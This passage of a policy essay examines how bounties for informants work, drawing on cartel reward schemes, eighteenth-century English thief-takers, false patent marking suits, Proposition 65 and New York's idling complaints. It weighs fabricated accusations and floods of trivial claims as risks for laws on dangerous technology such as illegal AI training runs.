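Most awards were far smaller. Competition Policy International's *South Korea Offers High Rewards to Steelmakers Price Fixing Whistleblowers* reports that the commission paid 20 informants a total of 1.89 billion won in the first half of 2021. If that total includes the scrap-metal award, the other 19 informants received an average of about $6,000 each.

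In June 2026, the commission removed the cap and set the basic reward at 10% of the whole fine. Asia Economy's *Cap on Rewards for Reporting Collusion Abolished* gives the example of a recent wheat-flour cartel fined 671 billion won. Under the new rules, an informant with the best evidence could have received 67.1 billion won, about 38 times the record reward. Awards that large could exhaust the commission's budget, so the government plans a separate fund for them.

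Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) pays much less. Its *Rewards for information about cartels* (2014) sets out a scheme in which officials decide at the end of an investigation whether to pay and how much. They consider what the information achieved, the harm it helped to stop, and the informant's effort and risk. The maximum is now £250,000, up from £100,000. Under the old maximum, an informant's tip led to fines of £2.8 million for two makers of furniture parts, so the reward could be at most about 4% of the fines. Even today's maximum would be less than 0.1% of a £280 million fine, though the insider's risk could be much greater.

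The US Justice Department's Antitrust Division launched its reward programme in July 2025. The presumed reward is 15% to 30% of a criminal fine of at least $1 million, though the division can decide not to pay. Several informants can share a reward, and an informant can still qualify after an investigation has begun by supplying evidence the division lacks.

The first award came on 29 January 2026. DOJ's *Antitrust Division and U.S. Postal Service Make First-Ever Whistleblower Payment* describes how staff at an online used-car auction company colluded with another firm to rig bids and place fake ones. EBLOCK, which bought the auction company and did not immediately stop the scheme, agreed to a $3.28 million fine. The informant received $1 million, about 30% of the fine, which is the maximum share.

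The Postal Service was involved because the programme relies on its legal power to pay for information about crimes that affect it. Arnold & Porter's *Check Is in the Mail* (2026) notes that the scheme took place online and that its only apparent connection to the post was some documents that conspirators had mailed. The division evidently reads the requirement loosely, but a conspiracy that used only encrypted messages might still not qualify. A legislature that wants to pay informants about dangerous technology should give the responsible agency its own power to do so.

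The American programme also makes employees race their employers to report. Once a company has a place in the queue for leniency, its employees will probably lose their chance of a reward, according to King & Spalding's *The Antitrust Division's New Whistleblower Rewards Program* (2026), by a former official who helped to launch the programme. An employee who hesitates for a week could therefore lose millions of dollars. The arrangement is still close to the combination that Aubert and colleagues recommend, since a company can remove its employees' temptation to report by confessing.

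All three schemes have received tips that led to fines, but their records don't show that cartels have become rarer. US officials describe a "frenzy" of informants and a "massive effect on case generation", but more tips could also mean more cartels or more mistaken reports. The CMA reports in *Cartels being first to apply for leniency matters more than ever* (2025) that its cases divide fairly evenly between those it finds itself and those that begin with leniency. The first group includes cases from data analysis and victims, so the split doesn't show how much the rewards contribute.

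South Korea has the longest record of the three, but its rewards in big cases were such a small share of the fines that we can learn little from them about large bounties. The 2026 change could provide better evidence. The basic rate for small cartels was already 10%, so if larger rewards lead to more reports, reports of large cartels should rise faster than reports of small ones.

### Whether to pay the guilty

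A participant often has the best evidence. Customers may notice that prices rose together, but someone who attended the meetings can identify who else was there and explain their coded messages. In an illegal training run, the engineer who falsified the computing logs may be the only person who can prove they are false.

A reward could lead someone to start an offence, report it and leave others to pay the fine. Aubert and colleagues would reward even the instigator, arguing that people would then be wary of joining any cartel. Players in Bigoni's experiment were less wary than Aubert and colleagues predict. They tried to start a cartel 48% of the time under rewards and 38% of the time under leniency, although almost every cartel under rewards ended in betrayal.

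The danger is also greater with employees than with companies, because a manager who rigs bids can leave the employer to pay the fine, while a company that organises a cartel risks its own money. If the fine were $100 million, a 30% reward would give that manager $30 million for exposing a crime that might not otherwise have happened.

The American programme excludes from rewards anyone who coerced others or was "clearly the leader or originator" of the crime. Gibson Dunn's *DOJ Antitrust Division Announces New Whistleblower Reward Program* (2025) points out that other participants can still claim. They can also apply for immunity from prosecution. South Korea's new rules instead reduce the reward by at most 30% for informants who took part or cooperated poorly.

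The CMA has given conflicting advice on whether cartel participants can receive a reward. Its 2014 policy normally offers them only immunity, but allows both when someone's role was minor, such as an employee whose superiors occasionally sent them to a cartel meeting. The CMA's *Working with us to tackle cartels* (2019) tells participants that they will not qualify for a reward, so an employee who read only the later advice might never report the cartel.

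The risk of getting no reward can discourage an informant more than a known reduction in the reward. The insider in the earlier example needs an $18 million reward. If she sees a 40% chance that officials will call her an originator and refuse to pay, she needs $30 million, compared with about $26 million if she knows they will deduct 30%. A guilty informant who also risks prison would need more in either case, unless the government offered immunity.

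Excluding organisers may also make the other conspirators trust them more, since organisers would have less to gain by talking. Bigoni and colleagues briefly tested a version of leniency that excluded the ringleader. It deterred as many cartels as ordinary leniency, but prices rose. They treat the result as very preliminary because they had not designed their experiment to answer this question.

A legislature can deny bounties to organisers but still offer them leniency. The United States generally denies them both, while the European Union has offered leniency since 2002 to ringleaders who did not coerce others. The European approach seems better for a dangerous technology, because the organiser may be the only person who knows where all the sites are. For everyone else who took part, a published scale of reductions in the bounty would preserve most of the incentive to report. Punishment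 can remain a separate decision, as it was for Birkenfeld, the UBS banker who received both a prison sentence and a bounty.

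## Preventing fabricated accusations

Cartel members who claim rewards are guilty themselves, but the offences they report really happened. A bounty can also tempt people to invent offences. In eighteenth-century England, men who made money from conviction rewards staged robberies and got innocent people hanged.

### The Macdaniel gang

England had no professional police force in 1692, and victims of serious crime often chose not to prosecute. Parliament therefore offered £40 to anyone who caught a highway robber and prosecuted him to conviction. It later extended the reward to burglary and several other crimes. From 1720, royal proclamations usually added £100 for street robberies in and around London, which brought the total to £140. An artisan's family spent about £40 a year at the time, according to *Blood Money and the Bloody Code* (Clayton and Shoemaker, 2022), a study of how the rewards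 changed English criminal justice.

The money attracted "thief-takers", private individuals who tracked down suspects for profit. Stephen Macdaniel and his partners arranged robberies themselves because it was easier than solving them. In February 1754, the authorities hanged Joshua Kidden for robbing a woman who was secretly working with the gang. That summer, an associate named Thomas Blee persuaded two young men, Peter Kelly and John Ellis, to help him rob a man near Deptford, just outside London. The victim, James Salmon, belonged to the gang. Other members then arrested Kelly and Ellis and let Blee escape.

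Joseph Cox, the high constable for that part of Kent, tracked Blee down and got him to confess. Cox let Kelly and Ellis go to trial in August 1754, waited for the jury to convict them, and then had the gang arrested. One of its members, John Berry, had been helping to prosecute robbery suspects in London since at least 1733.

The courts struggled to punish the gang. In 1756 they convicted four members of conspiracy and sentenced them to prison and the pillory, where a crowd killed one of them. A jury also convicted Macdaniel and Berry of murdering Kidden through false testimony. But lawyers doubted that false testimony counted as murder, and neither man was hanged.

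### How rewards changed trials

Scandals like this one show what a reward can tempt people to do, but they are weak evidence about ordinary cases. Clayton and Shoemaker collected Treasury records of 2,251 rewards from sample years between 1727 and 1784 and identified 588 people who had received a share. They then compared the payments with records of 75,742 theft trials at the Old Bailey, London's main criminal court, and with a smaller set of prosecutions in south-west England.

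Prosecutions rose when rewards did. Clayton and Shoemaker compared periods with and without the £100 proclamations, which lapsed three times between 1720 and 1752. The Old Bailey tried over two-thirds more people for highway robbery when the extra £100 was available. But governments issued the proclamations when they thought robbery was getting worse, so some of the increase may reflect more robberies. Over the ten years after Parliament abolished automatic rewards in 1818, the main rewarded offences fell from 10.5% of Old Bailey trials to 6.8%.

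Verdicts also became harsher. Juries often convicted a thief of a lesser offence to spare him the death penalty, but the reward was paid only for a conviction on the full charge. Victims and witnesses therefore had a reason to describe more violence than they had seen. Between 1720 and 1751, juries found 52.8% of highway robbery defendants guilty of the full offence, compared with 32.6% of defendants in general. If partial verdicts are included, the rewarded offences did not have unusually high conviction rates. The rewards may therefore have increased the severity of guilty verdicts more than their frequency.

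Juries might also have treated robbers harshly without any reward, because robbery frightened people. In south-west England, where nobody could claim the extra £100, juries fully convicted 52.3% of highway robbery defendants around 1750. The London figure was almost the same, which suggests that the extra money had little effect on verdicts. The £40 reward was available in both places, so this comparison can't show whether it affected them.

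A full conviction for one of these crimes carried an automatic death sentence, though pardons saved about half of those condemned in London. Between 1783 and 1787, London executed 231 people for highway robbery, burglary and housebreaking, more than two-thirds of all its executions. Rewards were only one cause, since the government had also become less willing to pardon violent robbers. But people began to call the rewards "blood money", and Clayton and Shoemaker argue that disgust at them helped to turn the public against hanging. By the time Parliament abolished the rewards, critics were complaining that they encouraged perjury and made juries reluctant to convict. Witnesses who lied for rewards thus made honest witnesses who accepted them less believable.

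### What made the frauds possible

The Old Bailey's judges decided how to divide the reward money, but rewards followed 94.7% of full convictions for the three main offences, so a false witness usually only had to deceive the jury to be paid.

Juries were often easy to fool. A street robbery left little physical evidence, and the same small group could supply the victim, make the arrest, testify and share the reward. Most defendants were poor and had no lawyer. Clayton and Shoemaker cite the legal historian John Langbein, who found that judges began to allow defence lawyers partly because they distrusted thief-takers.

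The state also paid the same amount however poor the defendant was, so Kidden was worth £40 to the gang even though he could never have paid a fine. A modern informant who is paid a share of the fine gains nothing by framing someone with no money, and a company with money can usually afford a good lawyer.

Offering fixed sums for reporting chip smugglers who have no money could encourage false accusations. If the reward depends on a conviction, a warehouse worker with no savings and no lawyer becomes an attractive person to accuse. It would be safer to pay a share of the value of the chips reported, because someone who planted $1 million of chips and received 30% of their value for reporting them would lose $700,000.

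### Balancing the reward against the penalty for lying

*Whistleblower Rewards, False Reports, and Corporate Fraud* (Buccirossi, Immordino and Spagnolo, 2017) models the choice a potential liar faces. A company first decides whether to break a rule. An employee sees what it did and decides whether to accuse it, truthfully or falsely. If a court then convicts the company, the employee receives a reward, R, but if the court clears it, the employee pays a sanction, S.

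Courts make two kinds of error. Let a be the chance that the court convicts an innocent company, and b the chance that it clears a guilty one. A false accusation is worth making when:

a × R > (1 − a) × S

A true accusation is worth making when:

(1 − b) × R > b × S

The designer wants the second condition to hold and the first to fail, so the sanction must be large enough to deter liars but small enough that honest employees will still take the risk of reporting. Dividing both conditions by R shows that they depend on the ratio of the sanction to the reward. If a legislature doubles the reward, it must also double the minimum sanction for lying.

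The next table applies the two conditions to an $18 million reward, the amount the insider in the earlier example needed before she would report.

| | Accurate court | Weak court |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of convicting an innocent company | 1% | 45% |
| Chance of clearing a guilty company | 20% | 45% |
| Smallest sanction that stops false accusations | $0.18 million | $14.7 million |
| Largest sanction that honest employees will risk | $72 million | $22 million |

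The legislature can choose from a wide range of sanctions if the court is accurate, but the range is narrow if the court is weak, and every sanction in it would ruin almost anyone. An honest employee who reported a violation to a weak court would have a 45% chance of being ruined, so a cautious one would stay silent even though reporting pays on average. If the court were no more accurate than a coin toss, any sanction that stopped liars would also stop everyone else.

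Wrongful fines also weaken deterrence. In the earlier example of the weak court, if employees accuse every company, breaking the rule raises a company's chance of a fine only from 45% to 55%. With a $120 million fine, that adds $12 million to its expected fines, too little to deter a company that would gain $40 million by breaking the rule.

Judges may respond to paid witnesses by demanding stronger proof, which reduces wrongful convictions but lets more guilty companies go free. Suppose a stricter standard in the accurate court cuts wrongful convictions from 1% to 0.1% but raises wrongful acquittals from 20% to 70%. A guilty company's expected fine then falls from $96 million to $36 million, so breaking the rule becomes profitable. Only better evidence and better judges reduce both errors, so Buccirossi and colleagues find that greater accuracy is the only improvement with no drawback except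 its cost. They advise countries with unreliable courts not to offer rewards.

Retaliation makes the balance harder to achieve, because employees who might face it need a larger reward to report violations, and larger rewards must be matched by tougher penalties for lying.

### What a lie is worth

In the simple version of the model, every accuser whose case fails faces a penalty, including honest ones. Buccirossi and colleagues therefore add a second trial, in which a court decides whether the accuser lied. Many liars would be cleared at that trial or never face it.

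Suppose a false accusation has a 1% chance of winning an $18 million reward, and the authorities punish 20% of the lies that fail. The lie is worth $180,000 before any punishment. The liar has a 99% chance of failing and then a 20% chance of punishment, or 19.8% overall. The sanction must therefore exceed $180,000 ÷ 0.198, or about $909,000. (The model assumes that each court errs less than half the time, so this 20% punishment rate is outside its range, but the arithmetic works in the same way.)

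The necessary sanction grows quickly as conditions get worse:

| Reward | Chance that a lie succeeds | Share of failed lies punished | Sanction needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| $18 million | 1% | 20% | $0.9 million |
| $36 million | 1% | 20% | $1.8 million |
| $18 million | 1% | 5% | $3.6 million |
| $18 million | 5% | 20% | $4.7 million |
| $18 million | 20% | 5% | $90 million |

The same calculation helps explain the Macdaniel gang. If half of their prosecutions succeeded and the courts punished one in twenty of the failed ones, the penalty would have had to exceed £800 to make a false accusation for a £40 reward unprofitable. An artisan's family would have spent about that much in twenty years.

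Few people could pay a $909,000 fine. If a liar has only $100,000, raising the fine above that amount makes no difference to her, and her expected punishment is $19,800 for a lie worth $180,000. Buccirossi and colleagues conclude that large rewards need criminal penalties for lying, since prison deters people who have no money. It would take a sentence of just over three years to deter someone who would give up $300,000 to avoid a year in prison. Buccirossi and colleagues suggest that Europe's milder penalties for false reports may explain why rewards meet more opposition there.

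A legislature could instead try to catch more lies. But if the most a liar can lose is $200,000, the authorities would have to punish about 91% of failed lies, which seems unrealistic. Making informants pay a deposit would also deter liars, but it would exclude honest technicians who can't afford one.

Most current employees have another reason not to lie. The insider in the example expects to lose $1.8 million from her career if she reports anything, true or false, which is ten times what the lie is worth. The people most tempted to lie are therefore those who have already lost their jobs, those about to leave the industry, and outsiders whom the company cannot hurt. Stronger protection against retaliation helps honest employees but also weakens this deterrent to lying.

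A liar may demand money from a company for staying silent rather than report it to the authorities. An innocent company that faces a 1% chance of a wrongful $120 million fine should be willing to pay up to $1.2 million to prevent the accusation, far more than the $180,000 the liar could expect from the reward. Thief-takers made similar threats, and the historian Ruth Paley describes the Macdaniel gang as blackmailers as well as perjurers. A credible penalty for lying gives the company a reason to refuse, because the blackmailer would lose by carrying out the threat. A legislature can also make it a crime to demand money in return for not reporting.

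### How common fabrication is

Opponents of rewards often predict a wave of malicious reports. According to National Law Review, the Bank of England has warned that rewards could encourage malicious reporting and even entrapment. Supporters answer that this has not happened in the United States. Their main source is Nyreröd and Spagnolo's review *Myths and Numbers on Whistleblower Rewards* (2017), which FREE Policy Briefs cited when reporting that very few cases are known.

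Kohn, Kohn & Colapinto's *False Narratives Around False Whistleblower Reporting* tries to count abusive whistleblower suits under the False Claims Act. The firm represents whistleblowers, so it has an interest in a low number. Whistleblowers filed 15,964 suits under the Act between fiscal years 1987 and 2023. The firm searched a legal database for cases in which defendants asked the whistleblower to pay their legal fees because the suit was frivolous or meant to harass them. It found 121 requests, of which judges granted 43. The firm calls this 0.0027% of all suits, but 43 out of 15,964 is 0.27%.

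Even the corrected figure is low, but it doesn't measure fabrication directly. A suit can be frivolous without containing a lie, so the count includes some suits that weren't fabricated. It also omits fabricated suits that the relator dropped early, that the defendant settled, or in which the defendant didn't think a fee request was worth the trouble. The fee rule covers only suits that the relator pursued without the government, so the denominator should be smaller than 15,964.

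Perjury convictions would be a more direct measure of fabrication, but prosecutors rarely have time to pursue someone whose tip went nowhere. If 1% of the SEC's roughly 15,000 annual tips were fabricated and staff simply set them aside, 150 fabricated tips a year would leave no public record.

These counts all miss the lies that succeed, because a successful lie looks like a true report. The Macdaniel gang was already active in England by 1753, yet a careful observer that year might have concluded that the country had little trouble with fabrication. The best-known cases were old. The authorities had executed Jonathan Wild, a thief-taker, in 1725, and John Waller had repeatedly accused innocent men of robbery between 1730 and 1732. The system might even have seemed to be working, because judges had distrusted Waller and spared all but one of the men he got condemned.

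Historians still disagree about how many thief-takers were corrupt, although they have far better records of those trials than anyone has of the SEC's tips. Paley thinks corruption was endemic. Clayton and Shoemaker find little evidence that it was widespread outside the famous scandals, and note that 91.5% of the reward recipients they traced around 1730 collected at only one court session. They accept that nobody can now estimate the true number.

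An agency could better estimate how many of its tips are fabricated by auditing a random sample. If auditors investigated 300 tips thoroughly and found no fabrications, they could be about 95% confident that fewer than 1% of all tips were fabricated. They should also sample cases that led to awards and check whether the penalty would still be justified without the informant's statements. These audits would miss the most convincing fabrications, but they would be much better evidence that fabrication is rare than a lack of scandals.

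Laboratory experiments could help show how rewards affect false reporting, because the researcher knows who is lying. The main experiments on rewards have not tested this. In Bigoni's cartel experiment, for instance, only members of a real cartel could report one, so no accusation could be false. Mechtenberg, Muehlheusser and Roider ran a laboratory experiment on protection from dismissal, which an unproductive employee might gain by making a false report. Protection that was easy to obtain led to more true reports and more false ones, and the false ones made prosecutors less willing to investigate. Job protection is a different incentive from money, but the experiment shows that a scheme can attract both honest and false reports.

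The American record therefore shows only that proven fabrications are rare in schemes with capable courts, wealthy defendants and agencies that check evidence before acting. Fabrication might not stay rare if a legislature paid fixed sums for convicting poor defendants, or set up a scheme in a country with weak courts.

### What safeguards cost honest informants

The most useful protection seems to be a rule that the agency pays only when evidence outside the informant's control supports the accusation. For a claim about an illegal training run, the agency might require electricity records from the power company or purchase records from the chip supplier, since the informant could have altered the developer's own logs.

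Suppose this rule cuts a lie's chance of success from 1% to 0.1%, but also blocks one true report in five. The honest insider's chance of payment falls from 0.1 to 0.08, so the reward she needs rises from $18 million to $22.5 million. The expected payout from a lie still falls, from $180,000 to $22,500. The rule most hurts informants who saw or heard something that left no trace, such as a manager's spoken order to ignore a failed safety test.

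A second witness can also corroborate an accusation. When Congress considered cartel rewards in 2011, enforcement officials worried that juries would distrust paid witnesses. Nyreröd and Spagnolo (2021), in *A Fresh Look at Whistleblower Rewards*, propose rewarding the first conspirator who reports and giving the second only leniency, so that the second can testify without having been paid. This suits cartels, which involve many people, but would help little with a two-person laboratory project where one of the two is the informant.

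Corroboration also works badly against staged offences, because the offence really takes place, as it did when Salmon's robbers took his property. An engineer could use a colleague's password to start an illegal training run and then report it, and every outside record would confirm the breach. Investigators therefore need to ask who started the offence as well as whether it happened. This also burdens honest informants, since an engineer who took part on a manager's orders will face hard questions about her own role.

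Many American schemes pay only after collecting a penalty, so a liar has to fool the agency, and often a court, before receiving anything. The legal scholar Amanda Rose, quoted by Buccirossi and colleagues, thinks this rule and the threat of a perjury charge are enough to prevent outright fabrication at the SEC. But England also paid only after a conviction, so the rule's protection depends on the quality of the investigation and trial that come before payment. Once a lie has fooled a court, waiting to collect the penalty adds little protection beyond giving someone more time to expose it.

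Paying by results also encourages honest witnesses to exaggerate. At a 1786 Old Bailey trial, the judge complained that a witness had "strained the evidence" when a reward was at stake. Modern schemes can have a similar effect. Under the SEC's rules, an informant gets nothing from a $900,000 penalty but can get $330,000 from a $1.1 million one. Someone whose evidence supports the smaller penalty therefore has a strong reason to describe the violation as slightly worse than it was.

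An agency can reduce this temptation by recording the informant's full account at the start, before anyone knows how large the penalty might be. It can also let the defendant's lawyers ask about the reward in court, though the informant loses some credibility and perhaps some privacy. For honest informants, the main drawback of payment by results is the wait, so they need a larger reward.

Honest informants lose little from perjury liability if courts punish only people who knew they were lying, but they can lose a lot if courts make mistakes. Suppose the authorities wrongly punish 10% of the honest informants who fail to win a reward. With a sanction of $909,000, the insider's expected loss is about $82,000, and her reward would have to rise by roughly $800,000 to compensate. If the punishment is prison, some honest people won't report for any reward. Prosecutors should therefore have to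 prove that the informant lied deliberately, and the failure of a case should never be sufficient proof by itself.

Anonymity makes lies harder to punish because the authorities can't prosecute someone they can't identify. An informant who reports to the SEC through a lawyer has to give the agency a name only to collect a reward, so a liar whose tip earns nothing may never be identified. To deter these liars too, the lawyer can keep a signed statement that names the informant and hand it over only if the agency has good reason to suspect a deliberate lie. This protects most honest informants well, but a nervous one may not trust an agency to decide when the name should be revealed.

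The last safeguard is to ensure that investigators do not benefit financially from convictions. In 1749, the London magistrate Henry Fielding founded the Bow Street Runners, a force that helped to create modern detective work. He could pay them only a small retainer, so they depended on rewards for the rest of their income and had a financial interest in every conviction. In 1816, one of their own officers, John Townshend, told Parliament that such men were "dangerous creatures" because their testimony could decide a close case.

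A modern scheme should bar investigators and their families from claiming rewards, and have officials who did not work on the case decide awards. It should also fund the agency from general taxes, so that staff jobs do not depend on penalties. These rules shut out some honest people. An inspector who finds a hidden computing cluster in her own time would receive nothing, and a private investigator who spends a year tracing smuggled chips would have to hand the evidence to officials, who might start over or drop the case.

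## Preventing floods of trivial claims

Penalties for lying don't stop trivial claims, because those claims are true. Insiders mostly come across violations during their work, but outsiders can search full-time if the evidence is on a label or a public street. Someone who searches only for money compares the expected reward with the cost, as an insider does, but their only costs are those of finding the breach and filing the claim. They don't consider how much harm the breach does. Suppose a hidden pathogen experiment carries a $1 million reward, but investigating it costs $200,000 and has a 10% chance of success. A searcher who tries loses $100,000 on average. If 1,000 labelling mistakes each cost $50 to find, and 95% of the claims earn a $500 reward, the same searcher can make $425,000.

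### False patent numbers

The United States has had a law against false patent marking since 1842. It punished companies that put a patent number on a product the patent did not cover, if they meant to deceive the public. The fine was up to $500 "for every such offense", and anyone could sue for it and keep half, according to the patent blog Point of Novelty (2009). A false number can lead a competitor to abandon a product for fear of infringing the patent, but it often does no harm.

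Many trial courts treated each decision to mark products as one offence, according to the law firm Proskauer, so a relator could win at most $250 from a whole production run. A trial judge fined Forest Group $500 for falsely marking a shipment of stilts for construction workers, according to Filewrapper's *False marking applies on a per article basis* (2010). In December 2009, the Federal Circuit, the appeals court for patent cases, rejected the per-decision approach and ruled that each stilt was a separate offence. The court thought that one fine per decision would not give relators "sufficient financial motivation", as the Institute for Policy Innovation's *Out of Balance* notes. Forest Group's final fine was only $6,840, or $180 a stilt.

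The ruling mattered much more for mass-produced goods. Matthew Pequignot, a patent lawyer, had already sued Solo Cup over expired patent numbers on more than 21 billion cup lids. At $500 a lid, the maximum fine would have exceeded $10 trillion. The numbers were part of the moulds, and Solo had decided, on legal advice, to remove them only as the moulds wore out. In 2010, the Federal Circuit found that Solo had not meant to deceive anyone. Judges could also set the fine at a fraction of a penny per article, but even a tenth of a cent per lid would have cost Solo about $22 million. Other defendants had a reason to settle because they could not predict what fine a judge would choose.

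Relators filed more than 150 suits in the three months after the stilts ruling. The Institute for Policy Innovation says about as many were filed in the previous ten years, while Law Journal Newsletters (2010) counts only about 40 from 2000 to 2009. The suits involved products such as kites, bow ties, mascara and toilet plungers, according to Corporate Counsel Business Journal's *Federal Circuit Ignites Interest in False Patent Marking Lawsuits*. A relator could find a patent number on a product in a shop and look up when the patent had expired.

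Few of these relators had suffered any harm. None of the first 25 or so suits seems to have come from a competitor of the defendant (Arnold & Porter, 2010). In 2010, relators sued almost 900 defendants, and most of the relators were small outfits that lawyers apparently controlled (Farella Braun + Martel's *Exposure And Settlement Value In False Marking Claims*).

Congress ended the rush in September 2011 with the America Invents Act, which also applied to cases already in court. Only the federal government can now sue for the $500 fine. Private parties can sue only if the false marking has injured them as competitors, and they receive compensation instead of a bounty. Leaving an expired patent's number on a product it once covered is no longer a violation.

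This reform suits a law that mainly protects competitors, but it would be a poor model for laws on dangerous technology. An illegal pathogen experiment can endanger a city without reducing any competitor's sales. Congress also had milder options, such as keeping the bounty but returning to one fine per decision.

### Common informers in England

Common informers were private people who sued under English laws that gave them a share of the fine. London Lives' *Prosecutors and Litigants* reports that from the sixteenth century, several trade laws offered half the fine. Parliament used these rewards for offences with no individual victim to complain. William Payne, an eighteenth-century carpenter, brought cases over building regulations and over forestalling, which meant buying up goods before they reached the market. Religious zeal and civic duty, as well as money, seem to have motivated him,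 but neighbours generally despised informers and accused them of profiting from other people's misery.

This contempt turned violent after the Gin Act of 1736. The Act required anyone selling spirits in small quantities to buy a £50 licence, which few could afford. Street sellers without one faced a £10 fine, and half of it went to the informer, who could prove the offence by buying a drink. Many Londoners did not consider gin-selling a crime, and many of the sellers were poor women. Crowds beat informers, ducked them in ponds and killed several. Parliament made such attacks a felony in 1738, but enforcement still collapsed, and the Act was repealed in 1743.

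Informers also revived laws that officials had stopped enforcing. The Sunday Observance Act of 1780 banned paid entertainment on Sundays, but by the 1920s many local authorities allowed cinemas to open. In 1931, Millie Orpen, a solicitor's clerk, sued a cinema company under the Act and won £5,000. Parliament soon legalised Sunday films where local authorities agreed. In 1951, it abolished common informer suits but kept most of the underlying offences, with ordinary fines.

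A compute limit could become outdated much faster than a Sunday law, so a legislature could make each bounty expire after a few years unless legislators vote to renew it.

### Chemical warnings in California

Proposition 65, which California voters passed in 1986, requires businesses to warn people before exposing them to listed chemicals that cause cancer or reproductive harm. A private enforcer must give 60 days' notice and can then sue if no public prosecutor has taken up the case. The enforcer keeps a quarter of any penalty. Penalties can reach $2,500 a day per violation, and the defendant may also have to pay the enforcer's lawyers, according to Keller and Heckman's *July 2025 Bounty Hunter Plaintiff Claims*.

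An enforcer can buy a product and have a laboratory test it for a listed chemical. The business then has to prove that the exposure is too small to need a warning, which can require expensive experts. A shop that has sold an unlabelled product for a year could face a maximum penalty of $912,500 for one violation. If defending the case would cost $150,000, the shop may pay $40,000 to settle even if it expects to win.

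Enforcers sent 623 new and amended notices in July 2025 and 404 that December, according to Keller and Heckman's monthly counts. They move quickly to new targets. Bisphenol S, a chemical in some receipt paper, accounted for nearly a fifth of all notices in 2025, though penalties for it became available only at the end of 2024. LexBlog's *2025 California Proposition 65 Trends* (2026) reports that two enforcers have sued hundreds of companies over the chemical.

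Supporters credit the law with making products safer, because many companies would rather remove a chemical than print a cancer warning. In the 1990s, suits by the state and environmental groups led tap manufacturers to reduce the lead in drinking water. Many of today's notices also concern real hazards. Lead alone accounted for 716 notices in the third quarter of 2025, according to Bureau Veritas' *CA Proposition 65* (2025).

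Critics of California's Proposition 65 say that it rewards lawyers for finding traces of chemicals, and that warnings have become so common that people ignore them. California has added filters. A 2001 law requires private enforcers to certify that they consulted an expert who reviewed the evidence. Since 2013, businesses have been able to avoid a lawsuit over certain missing warnings, such as those about alcohol or car exhaust in garages, by fixing the problem within 14 days and paying a small penalty. Neither change helps a company whose receipt paper contains bisphenol S.

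A federal court has gone further for acrylamide, a chemical that forms in fried or baked starchy food. The court ruled that compulsory warnings about acrylamide in food were unconstitutional because scientists disagree about the risk, and it barred the state and private enforcers from suing to enforce them. California's attorney general appealed in June 2025, LexBlog reports.

### Idling trucks in New York

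New York City bans most vehicles from idling for more than three minutes, or one minute beside a school or park. Residents can film a truck or bus breaking the rule and send the video to the city's Department of Environmental Protection (DEP). They receive 25% of the fine if DEP brings the case and the company pays, or 50% if they pursue the case themselves. The usual fine is $350, so the 25% reward is $87.50, according to Land Line's *NYC's anti-idling 'bounty hunter' program challenged in federal court* (2026).

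Idling complaints in New York City rose from 49,000 in 2022 to 124,000 in 2024, and the top earner has made $895,737 (WDEF's *NYC Citizens Earn Nearly $1M Each Reporting Idling Vehicles, Prompting Reform Efforts*). By 21 May 2026, the city had received 62,680 complaints that year, an annual pace of about 162,000 (NYC Mayor's Office's *Mamdani Administration Recovers More Than $9 Million in Unpaid Amazon Idling Fines*, 2026).

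Idling is less trivial than an old patent number, because exhaust fumes contribute to asthma and heart disease. Supporters say the city barely enforced its rule before it began promoting the rewards in 2018. George Pakenham, who campaigned for the scheme, told CBS News that it had earned the city just under $70 million. The hearings office upholds more than 90% of the cases it hears.

There is less evidence that the air has improved. Supporters say large companies have changed their behaviour, and after 420 complaints, the armoured-car firm Loomis promised in 2023 to electrify its fleet. But several armoured-car companies later broke similar promises, according to Streetsblog NYC's *'Pay-to'Play' Jersey Rep. Josh Gottheimer Wants to Kill Citizen Idling Enforcement* (2026). Complaints also come mostly from wealthier areas, according to DEP maps in citymeetings.nyc's *CACP's failure to improve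 air quality in environmental justice communities* (2024). People film where trucks are plentiful and filming is convenient, which may not be where the pollution is worst.

Companies complain that they learn of accusations too late to defend themselves. A trucking lobbyist said that notices arrived an average of nine months after the alleged violation (citymeetings.nyc's *Testimony by Zach Miller* (2024)). By then, a driver may not remember why the engine was running. Critics also object that the city pays no fines for its own vehicles.

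Companies cause some of the delay. Reinvent Albany's *Polluting Buses Gaming NYC OATH Hearing Process* (2026), an analysis by supporters of the scheme, found that 19% of hearings in one month of 2026 had been rescheduled. One sightseeing company had paid for only 351 of the 1,827 violations the hearings office had found against it. The office told Meyer (2026), in *Watchdog*, that its rules apply equally to everyone and do not allow indefinite delays.

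DEP has gradually demanded better evidence. Since late 2023, for example, the video itself has had to show the licence plate. NYC DEP's *Citizens Air Complaint Program* also warns the agency may reject complaints filed more than 90 days after the event, under a 2022 rule. Yet in 2024 DEP's commissioner, Rohit Aggarwala, told the City Council there was no time limit, so the agency may not have been enforcing that rule.

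A 2024 bill to halve the rewards and require people to file within five days did not pass. Another bill, intro.nyc's *NYC Council Introduction 561* (2026), would set deadlines, change the reward rates, let companies fix some violations and add a code of conduct for filers. It was still in committee on 1 December 2026. Two members of Congress have proposed banning the rewards, and bus and trucking associations have each sued the city in federal court.

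### When true reports overwhelm an agency

By early 2025, idling complaints took up 94% of administrative staff time and 65% of inspectors' time in DEP's air and noise division (citymeetings.nyc's *Air, noise, and hazardous materials enforcement* (2025)). The agency received 18,000 complaints that January, including 1,700 that one person filed in a single day. Aggarwala said this work was crowding out enforcement against construction noise and dust, as transcribed in citymeetings.nyc's *Challenges with citizen air complaint program and its impact on DEP resources* (2025).

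Filming 1,700 trucks for just over three minutes each would take one camera about 87 hours, so that person must have saved up many of the videos. Requiring people to file within a few days of filming would spread out the claims and give companies earlier notice, but it would not reduce the total much. Punishing fraud would reduce it even less, since DEP issued fraud summonses to only 4 of more than 900 filers in 2023.

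The SEC can set weak tips aside, but it must first read enough of them to know which are weak. In fiscal 2025, two people sent it roughly 12,000 tips, or about 48 every working day between them. The year before, two people sent more than 14,000 of the about 25,000 tips it received.

Since 2020, the SEC has been able to permanently bar people from seeking awards if they file three frivolous applications. Staff must first warn them and let them withdraw the applications. In 2021, the SEC barred two people who had each filed hundreds. But the rule covers only applications for awards, so a barred person can still send tips for investigators to read.

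Banning prolific filers would risk losing valid tips. Harry Markopolos, a financial analyst, repeatedly warned the SEC from 2000 onwards that Bernard Madoff was running a fraud, and staff failed to act until it collapsed in 2008. Ranking tips by the sender's record would be safer. If someone's first 1,000 tips were worthless, staff could use software to check later ones for new evidence and read a random sample in full.

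### Which filters stop trivial claims

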